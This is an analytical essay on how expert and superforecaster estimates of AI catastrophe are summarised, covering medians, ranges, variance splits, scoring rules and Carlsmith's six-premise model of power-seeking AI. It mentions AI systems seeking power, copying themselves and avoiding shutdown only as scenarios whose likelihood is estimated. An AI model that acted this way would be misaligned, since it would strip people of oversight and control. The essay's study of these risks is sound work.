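The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction shrinks as a ratio but grows in percentage points between the 2030 and 2100 forecasts. The experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and eight times for 2100, while the difference rises from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points.

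These figures are easy to mix up. At one point in the interview, even Karger gives 6% and 1% as the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI, but those were their medians for extinction from any cause.

The medians also depend on who is counted. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters and 21 of the AI experts answered a follow-up survey that asked about extinction again. For comparison, Hadshar recalculated the tournament medians using only those people's original tournament forecasts. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.38% to 0.225% and the experts' from 3% to 2%.

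Selecting people by reciprocal score makes a much larger difference. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. Using only these top scorers would have cut the headline expert figure from 3% to 0.24%, based on five people. Hadshar is rightly cautious about this. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small circle and often discuss forecasts together.

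Participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their medians for extinction differed eightfold.

### Why discussion didn't narrow the gap

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, that in four months of discussion neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where no answer would ever prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and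 overestimated how worried other people were.

Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Others blamed fatigue or doubted that comment threads were adequate. Another commenter said that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

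Whatever the reason, the lack of movement affects how the answers should be combined. Averaging works well when people make separate errors about the same thing, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, because the errors tend to cancel. If two groups have read each other's arguments for months and still differ by a factor of eight, their answers seem to come from different views of how the world works more than from separate errors, and the average may be no closer to the truth than either answer.

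### What a median near zero conceals

The institute published the individual answers, so they can be plotted by powers of ten. For extinction from AI by 2100, the superforecasters' highest answer is about 100 billion times their lowest, excluding six who said exactly zero. At least one in ten superforecasters gave an answer below 0.00002%, or one in five million.

On a chart scaled from 0% to 100%, half of the superforecasters clump together at the bottom, though their estimates of the risk range from about one in 300 to less than one in a billion. The 29 AI experts are more spread out than the superforecasters on this chart but closer together on a logarithmic one. Two experts gave far lower answers than the rest, whose answers ranged fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For extinction by 2030, however, the experts' answers span roughly ten orders of magnitude.

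The answers span eleven orders of magnitude, partly because people could type as many zeros as they liked. Much of that range lies among answers so small that nobody could have evidence to tell them apart. The upper end is more important, but the median doesn't show the spread at either end. It would be 0.38% whether everyone in the upper half had said 0.5% or 50%. Across all participants, excluding zeros, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

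In a group like this, the headline figure depends largely on the rule used to combine the answers. Converted into a risk per year, the 156 non-zero answers have a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.0055%. The mean is 22 times the geometric mean of odds.

Reporting a standard deviation with the median doesn't help much. For 2030, the institute's report gave the superforecasters' median as 0.0001% and the standard deviation as 2.6. The 2.6 was in percentage points, but the report put a percent sign on the medians and no unit on the standard deviations, so one reader took it for a multiple of the mean. A few high answers, including an initial forecast of 21.9%, produced nearly all of that spread, and a member of the institute's staff agreed that the figure was a little misleading for such a lopsided distribution.

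### A panel with nobody in the middle

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also chose 11 people concerned about AI whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

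The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These were the final answers:

| Group | Mean | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 sceptics | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| 11 concerned participants | 23.8% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' range of answers doesn't overlap with the concerned group's. The median of all 22 answers is 2.2%, a figure no participant gave. It is halfway between the sceptics' highest answer and the concerned group's lowest. The mean is about 12%, which is a hundred times the typical sceptic's answer and well below the typical concerned participant's.

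The public would have learned nothing about expert opinion from either figure, because the organisers had decided how many people to recruit from each side. If they had invited 14 concerned participants and eight sceptics, the median would have fallen within the concerned group's range. With the numbers reversed, it would have been 2% or lower. Larger surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree, since someone has to decide which conferences, companies or professions to include.

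The participants understood each other's arguments well enough to summarise them, but the gap between the two groups' estimates barely closed. The sceptics' median had started at 0.10% and the concerned group's at 25%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. One sceptic raised their estimate only to correct a typing error.

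Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the groups closer. The best question was whether independent testers would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The two groups' answers were much closer when they were asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low wellbeing. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics did not regard their own figures as reassuring, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

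A report of this study needs at least two numbers, one for each group, and preferably a sentence on what divides them. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary that the concerned participants put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

### Full statistics from a narrow group

A survey from February 2026 shows how much more organisers can report at almost no cost. It went to people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The organisers published the results for the 59 people who agreed to share their answers:

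| Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Full range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34.1% | 25% | 24.2 points | 14% to 50% | 5% to 95% |

A minority of very high answers pulls the mean above the median, and a quarter of the respondents put the risk at about 50% or higher. The interquartile range is more useful here than the standard deviation, because going two standard deviations below the mean, as people often do to sketch a plausible range, gives an impossible −14%.

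None of these statistics can show whose views are missing from the sample. The lowest answer was 5%, higher than the tournament's median AI expert gave for extinction and higher than any sceptic gave in the adversarial collaboration. People who think the risk is negligible rarely work on preventing it or get invited to a summit about it. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, given them essays by prominent people who hold those ideas, and then polled them. A representative of the organisers accepted that the group was selected but replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays, and that their views varied widely.

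The respondents also interpreted the question differently from one another. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

Self-selection can shape a sample as strongly as an organiser's choice of guests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts extinction question to attendees at an event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean in 2023, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced between the two surveys, but the paper also points to who chose to attend as an explanation for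 the gap.

### Counting the same opinion twice

All these rules treat each answer as a separate piece of information, but often it isn't. Geoffrey Hinton was unusually open about this in 2024, when he said publicly that he personally thought the existential risk was above 50%, but that 10% to 20% was more reasonable once he allowed for the opinions of other people he knew. Both are honest answers to "what is the risk?", and they differ by a factor of at least two and a half.

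An estimate that takes other people's opinions into account is probably the better guide for someone who has to make a decision, because other informed people may have noticed something he missed. In a survey, though, it causes double counting. Suppose three people, reasoning alone, arrive at 60%, 5% and 5%. The mean is 23.3%. If the first person moves to that mean before answering, the answers become 23.3%, 5% and 5%, and their mean is 11.1%. The two lower opinions are counted once in their owners' answers and again in the first person's.

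If all three make the same allowance, they all answer 23.3%. The mean is then correct, but their disagreement no longer appears in the data, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

The tournament's design dealt with part of this problem. Participants gave a first forecast before they saw anyone else's and, for reciprocal scoring, separately predicted what others would say. But the background material included earlier expert estimates where these existed, so even the first forecasts weren't fully independent. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people rely heavily on those around them. A survey could ask respondents for both kinds of figure Hinton gave, the one they reach from the arguments alone and the one they would act on after hearing everyone else's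 views.

### Half of AI researchers

Perhaps the best-known statistic about AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It spread widely in 2023, partly through a New York Times essay in which Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin attributed it to a survey of more than 700 researchers.

The statistic about "half of AI researchers" comes from a single question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The question was about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey had 738 respondents, but only 162 answered this question. Their median answer was 10%, so about 81 people gave 10% or more. They are the "half of AI researchers" in the statistic, which leaves out the size of the group, the words about disempowerment and the specific cause.

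The small number of respondents weakens the result less than critics sometimes suggest. With 162 respondents, sampling error would typically move the share who gave at least 10% by about four percentage points, and when Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023 with four times as many people, the share was 51%. Neither figure accounts for the large majority of researchers who didn't reply to the survey. The choice of question made more difference, since the broader question about AI advances in general had a median answer of only 5% in 2022.

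A median of 10% also means that at least half of the respondents gave 10% or less. A newspaper could have reported from the same 162 answers that half of AI researchers put the risk at no more than one in ten.

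## Which range to report

Many reports print a range beside the headline number, such as "23% (22% to 24%)". The range helps readers only if they know what it describes, because at least four kinds are in common use and they look the same in print.

LEAP's question about "rapid" AI progress shows how much the choice matters. The answers were forecasts of votes, not probabilities of rapid progress, but the statistics work the same way. Murphy and colleagues give a mean of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.1% to 23.7%. But the middle half of the experts gave answers from 10% to 30%. Someone who saw only the confidence interval would conclude that the experts nearly agreed.

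The confidence interval is so narrow because it covers only sampling error. For a panel of n people whose answers have a standard deviation of s, it is roughly

mean ± 1.96 × s/√n.

LEAP's published interval looks narrow even as a measure of sampling error. When the middle half of answers runs from 10% to 30%, the standard deviation is usually about 15 points. For 339 people, that gives an interval from 21.4% to 24.6%, twice as wide as the published one.

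### Four ranges side by side

Another LEAP question shows the other kinds of range. The experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. Each gave a best guess, a low value with a one-in-four chance that the true share would be lower, and a high value with a one-in-four chance that it would be higher. The median best guess was 18%.

| Range | What it tells readers | Example from LEAP |
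| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence interval of the mean | How far the panel's average might move if other people had answered | 22.1% to 23.7% ("rapid" scenario) |
| Interquartile range of best guesses | How much the experts disagree | 9% to 30% (work hours) |
| One person's own interval | How unsure a single expert is | 9% to 28% (work hours, typical expert) |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | What the experts, taken together, consider plausible | 7.3% to 34.6% (work hours) |

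The experts' best guesses and the typical expert's own interval cover nearly the same range by coincidence. If every expert had given a best guess of 18%, a low value of 5% and a high value of 40%, the interquartile range of the best guesses would have been zero, even though each expert would have been very unsure.

The typical expert's interval also combines two separate medians, 9% for the low values and 28% for the high values, which may come from different people. When Murphy and colleagues write that the median expert sees a 25% chance of a share above 28%, they mean the median of the high values, not one person's opinion. They warn against reading the two values as an ordinary confidence interval.

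Sampling from the pooled distribution is like picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's distribution. The pooled range therefore reflects both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty, and here it is wider than the range for either alone.

### A confidence interval around a catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026, gives a confidence interval for a much more alarming figure. Its 272 experts were presented with 24 risks and rated the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before until late 2030. One risk was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI abilities such as deception or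 weapons design that could cause mass harm. The mean probability of a catastrophe from these was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%.

The researchers calculated the interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the actual answers, allowing repeats, and records its mean. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval. The interval therefore measures only sampling error. The paper calls such intervals "confidence" intervals in the main text and "credible" intervals in a supplementary figure, though a credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Whichever term is used, the interval is for the panel's mean, so it would be wrong to report that experts put the risk between 17% and 26%.

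Readers can roughly estimate the disagreement from the interval. About 120 of the experts listed dangerous capabilities among their fields. With that many experts, an interval nearly ten points wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, which is larger than the mean of 21.5%. Nobody can answer below zero, so many experts must have answered well below the mean and some far above it. The paper confirms that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. An interquartile range would show this spread directly.

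Some of that disagreement may come from the definition. An outcome was catastrophic if it crossed the threshold in any one of ten areas of harm, so deaths, financial losses or a global collapse of democracy could each be enough. For example, an expert might give a 1% chance to a million deaths and a 20% chance to a $100 billion loss. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or 20.8%, and nearly all of that comes from the financial loss. Another expert could give the same answer while thinking mainly of deaths.

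The paper acknowledges that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, and that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match. For instance, permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. The financial threshold was $10 billion until a pilot test, when the researchers raised it to $100 billion because the annual damage from some of the risks already exceeded $10 billion.

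The study's best-known finding, that 18 risks have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, is less certain than it sounds. For false information, the mean was 12.8%, but the interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a different sample could have put the mean below 10%. The paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparison and says that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across it.

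The count also doesn't show how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 10% if they always occurred together, but about 85% if they were independent (1 − 0.9^18). The researchers didn't ask about this combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer it.

They add that the figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. The experts specialised in AI risk and had no track record as forecasters. Those who volunteered may worry more than their colleagues, and each rated only the fields most likely to worry them.

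The University of Queensland's press release on the study, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), includes none of these cautions and leaves out the intervals. It says that experts see "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes" within five years. That wording is defensible, because the chance of any catastrophe is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one. But the release introduces the count of 18 with "if no action is taken to reduce risk", while the experts had assumed that existing efforts would continue without any new ones.

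The release is only partly to blame. The paper's abstract reports the count of 18 but none of the cautions. Two of the most important cautions, on beliefs versus frequencies and on the combined probability, are in footnotes, where a reporter on a deadline would probably miss them.

### Splitting the spread in two

The pooled distribution mixes disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty, but the two can be separated. This is usually done with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or the square of the standard deviation.

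Suppose person i's distribution has mean mᵢ and variance sᵢ², and let M be the average of everyone's means. Let X be an outcome drawn from the distribution of a person chosen at random.

1. Split the distance between X and M at the person's own mean: X − M = (X − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − M).
2. Square both sides: (X − M)² = (X − mᵢ)² + 2(X − mᵢ)(mᵢ − M) + (mᵢ − M)².
3. Average over the outcomes that person i considers possible. The first term becomes sᵢ². The middle term vanishes, because X equals mᵢ on average. The last term stays as it is.
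4. Average over all the people.

The result is

total variance = average of sᵢ² + average of (mᵢ − M)².

The total variance is the average within-person variance plus the variance between people's means. If one expert expects 10 and another expects 30, each with a standard deviation of 5, the within-person variance is 5² = 25. The average of their means is 20 and each expert is 10 away from it, so the between-person variance, which measures disagreement, is 10² = 100. The total is 125, of which 80% is disagreement. The pooled standard deviation is √125, or about 11.2, more than twice either expert's own.

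Murphy and colleagues report that, across all the LEAP questions that let experts give a range, within-person uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. Among members of the public, within-person uncertainty accounted for only 37%.

Shares like these don't show how large either part is. For the question about work hours, the within-person share fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, even though the experts were less sure about 2030. The pooled standard deviation grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points, and the within-person part, expressed as a standard deviation, rose from about 4.6 to 16 points. Its share fell because disagreement grew faster, from about 3.4 to 15 points.

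Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists to forecast US economic growth, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress. They used these forecasts and each economist's probability of rapid progress to calculate the growth that economist expected if progress was not rapid. They could then divide the variance in forecasts for 2030 growth into four parts.

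| Source of variance | One person's uncertainty | Differences between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast the economy grows within a given AI scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which AI scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance, 78.7%, would remain even if the economists all held the same views and knew how fast AI would progress. Uncertainty and disagreement about AI progress account for only 5.2%. The paper concludes that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive.

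That conclusion needs care because the 5.2% was almost bound to be small. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and expected it to add about one percentage point to growth. A 14% chance of one extra point contributes only 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12 to a total variance of about 2.2. Karger and colleagues point out that two economists may imagine different AI systems when they read "rapid", in which case some of the 16.1% is really disagreement about AI. They think this effect is small because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios similarly.

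Disagreement is a much smaller part of the total here than in LEAP, probably because growth has a long record, while the experts on LEAP had to forecast things with hardly any history. The survey displayed that record prominently, and the median economist's overall forecast of 2.5% is close to recent experience. The size of that part also varies within the economists' survey. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, differences between people within a scenario made up 39.7% of the variance.

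Both studies had to fit a full distribution to three points per person. LEAP asked for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so the fitted curve below the 25th and above the 75th is partly guesswork, and the variance is especially sensitive to those extremes. Karger and colleagues also had to drop between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because those answers implied impossible distributions.

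A pooled distribution also isn't designed to be the most accurate forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many questions, their 50% ranges contain the outcome half the time and their 80% ranges 80% of the time. Pooling several well-calibrated forecasters can give a distribution that is too wide, because it adds their disagreement to uncertainty that each had already judged correctly. For growth under rapid progress, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.2% and 5.5%, while those of the pooled distribution were 1.2% and 6.4%. The pooled range better describes what economists believe, but the narrower range may predict growth more accurately.

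### Why the split misleads for rare events

The same formula works for yes-or-no questions if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, but the result can be absurd. A credence of p implies a variance of p(1 − p), and the variance of the whole pool depends only on the mean credence.

The two halves of panel B give estimates of 0.1% and 19.9%, a 199-fold difference. The mean is 10%, so the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each half is 9.9 percentage points from the mean, so disagreement contributes 0.099² = 0.0098, or only about 11% of the total. Reporting that "89% of the variance is within-person uncertainty" would be correct, but it would suggest that the two camps more or less agree.

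The problem gets worse as the event becomes rarer. If both credences are a hundred times smaller, 0.001% and 0.199%, the ratio between them is still 199, but the share of the variance due to disagreement falls to about 0.1%. This is because even a person who is certain that the probability is exactly 0.1% doesn't know whether the event will happen, and for rare events that uncertainty accounts for almost all of the total variance.

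Ratios are more informative here because they don't shrink when the event becomes rarer. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), are also more informative. In log-odds, where a tenfold change in the odds is about 2.3 units, 0.1% and 19.9% are 5.5 units apart, and 0.001% and 0.199% are 5.3 units apart, so the two panels are almost equally divided by this measure. Log-odds have the same problem with zeros and tiny answers as the geometric mean of odds. The two quartiles and the ratio between them serve most readers better. LEAP's even split between uncertainty and disagreement comes only from questions that asked for ranges, so nobody should apply it to the panel's forecasts of catastrophe.

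### How to word a range of dates

Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone are harder to summarise, because each person's answer is a curve of probabilities over the years. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote AI Impacts' reanalysis of its 2023 survey of AI researchers, proposes four changes to how the organisation reports these forecasts, and says how confident he is in each.

| Proposal | Effect | His confidence that it is an improvement |
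| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the middle half of respondents' curves | High | Very high |
| Combine the questions about tasks and occupations | High | Moderate |
| Take the median of the curves instead of the mean | High | Very low |
| Fit curves that pass through each person's exact answers | Minimal | High |

The choice between mean and median has a large effect on the dates, and it is the one he is least sure about. Earlier analyses used the mean, averaging everyone's curves into a pooled distribution. The median curve is always more concentrated because it leaves out much of the disagreement, so it is especially important to report the middle half of the responses with it. But the mean can give strange results. In the earlier analysis of the question about occupations, the combined curve didn't reach 80% until 2843.

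Adamczewski suggests three descriptions of different lengths. In the fullest, the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. A shorter version keeps the two dates and their median probabilities but leaves out the disagreement among experts. For readers who need something simpler still, he suggests "full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103".

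All three are better than the single year in which the curve crosses 50%, but the shortest has drawbacks. "Most likely" stands for a 60% chance, so there is a 40% chance that the date falls outside the range, and readers may mistake the two years for the earliest and latest opinions on the panel. Adamczewski concedes that even "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, since no expert answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

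No range is adequate when estimates cluster at both extremes. A plot of the probabilities that respondents gave for automating all occupations by 2080 and by 2100 showed a large group near zero and another near 100%. An interquartile range shows that opinions differ, but not that few people hold a view in between. A small histogram or a sentence giving the size of each group would show this split.

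### Scoring a range

A forecaster who always says "between 0% and 100%" will never be wrong, and never useful. The interval score, a standard rule for judging ranges, therefore charges for width as well as for misses:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range.

Here α is the probability that the forecaster places outside the range, so it is 0.5 for a 50% range and 0.2 for an 80% range. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people give 50% ranges for the same quantity, so 2/α is 4, and the outcome is 8.

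| Range | Width | Miss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 + 4 × 3 = 15 |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The narrow range scores worse. If the outcome had been 4, it would have scored better than the wider range, with 3 against 9 (lower is better). The two would have tied if the outcome had been 6.5.

The factor 2/α makes honest reporting the best strategy. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the top of a 50% range by one unit. The extra width adds one point to the penalty but reduces it by four points if the outcome is above the range. Raising the top therefore helps, on average, as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than one in four. The forecaster does best with a range that leaves exactly a quarter of their probability above it and, by the same reasoning, a quarter below it.

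LEAP uses an equivalent rule, which scores the 25%, 50% and 75% values separately. Adding the scores for the two outer values and multiplying the sum by four gives the interval score of the 50% range. Murphy and colleagues note that the rule rewards honesty only if the prize money rises in step with how well forecasters score. A large prize for the best forecaster tempts people to gamble on extreme answers.

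### How AI forecasts have fared

The simplest test of a set of ranges is coverage, the share of ranges that contained the outcome. For 50% ranges, that share should be close to half. Coverage should be reported with an interval score, because someone could pass the coverage test by giving an enormous range on half the questions and a range that can't contain the outcome on the rest.

As a related measure, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that forecasters in the 2022 tournament had assigned to what actually happened. The results for AI were known by mid-2025.

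| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results suggest that many of the superforecasters' ranges were too low, though they aren't coverage rates. The four results shouldn't count as four separate mistakes, because they all depend on how quickly language models improved, and a forecaster who misjudged that would probably have missed on every one. The same panel overestimated progress in green technology, expecting far more carbon capture and much cheaper hydrogen than there turned out to be.

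A group of 421 people recruited through the AI Digest newsletter and social media did better over a shorter period. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
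| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

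Comparing outcomes with median forecasts can reveal a bias, but it can't show how often forecasters' ranges would have included the outcome. Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast, which is little evidence of a general bias, because five or more would land there about 23% of the time if each outcome were equally likely to fall on either side. The miss on revenue is more informative about ranges, because a forecaster with a best guess of $16 billion would have needed a range reaching nearly twice that amount to include the result. Part of the miss may have come from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI attributes most of it to revenue growth of about 4.8 times in a single year.

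Judging coverage properly would take many more questions. Even with 100 independent questions, a panel whose true coverage is 50% will typically score about five points above or below that, so a result of 40% would be only borderline evidence of overconfidence. Questions about AI are far from independent, so even more would be needed.

A good record on such questions would also be little evidence that someone can forecast catastrophe. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the scores so far give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried forecasters more.

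## Risk models that multiply probabilities

Risk models that multiply the probabilities of separate steps have an advantage over surveys, because two people who disagree about the total can look for the step they disagree about. The drawback is that the total depends on how many steps the analyst chooses and on whether errors in different steps tend to occur together.

### Carlsmith's six premises

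The best-known model of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He worries that such systems would seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

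| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
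| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the calculation fails without that condition. For example, if two events each have a 10% chance and always happen together, the chance of both is 10%, but multiplying 10% by 10% gives 1%. Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which does no harm because he examines the argument without multiplying probabilities. Anyone who multiplied the probabilities of the restated claims would be making the mistake in the example.

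Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new figures for the premises. Raising the first five from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% would give 10.0%. No change is larger than 11 percentage points, and a reader might consider any one of them a matter of judgment, but together they roughly double the estimate.

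He was open about how unstable the figure was. Using low-end and high-end values for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. The original report's headline figure should therefore have been a range of 1% to 10%.

### Why the number of premises matters

Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the product. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get a product above about 53% from six premises (0.9^6), or above about 28% from twelve, whatever the evidence.

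People may also estimate a later premise without imagining that the earlier ones have come true. By the fifth premise, the reader should be picturing a world where badly controlled AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who still has today's world in mind will probably give too low a probability. Critics call the combination of these errors the multiple-stage fallacy.

As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think the check was worth much, since he was already used to the longer version and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also doesn't think fewer premises are always safer, because a short argument can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

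The product also covers only catastrophes in which all six premises hold. It excludes cases where one fails, such as a laboratory that might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases, so the 5% is a lower bound even for the kind of disaster he has in mind. The 5% also leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI that works as intended.

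In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. He thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Which outcome the steps describe can greatly change the estimate of someone who gives cautious answers. A person who assigns 80% to each of six steps towards catastrophe gets a 26% risk. If the same person assigns 80% to each of six steps needed for survival, the chance of survival is 26% and the risk is 74%. Which description is right depends on whether one safeguard would be enough to prevent disaster or every safeguard has to work.

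### Where the reviewers part

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, sent his report to outside reviewers with a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The foundation asked for rough probabilities and conceded that the claims were imprecise. Twelve reviewers, including philosophers and AI researchers, let it publish their answers. Their overall risk estimates ranged from 0.00002% (one in five million) to more than 77%, with a median of about 2.8% and a mean of about 17%.

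Ten of the twelve gave a plain figure for at least five of the six premises. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters the same questions, and their medians are in the last column.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest and highest of ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
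| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |

Thorstad gave the lowest total, and nearly all of the difference between his total and Carlsmith's comes from two premises. Thorstad put the third at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%, while Carlsmith put both at 40%. With Carlsmith's figures for those two premises, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%. He chose such low figures because he had seen no good positive argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and because he doubted any loss of human control would be permanent.

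A very low factor affects the total far more than a very high one. Changing a premise from 99% to 99.99% raises the total by about 1%, while changing it from 1% to 0.01% divides the total by a hundred. For this reason, a commenter in the discussion of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggested being more hesitant about very low factors than about very high ones. That seems right for claims as loosely worded as these. Nobody has evidence that distinguishes 0.1% from 1% on the third premise, but the choice changes the total tenfold.

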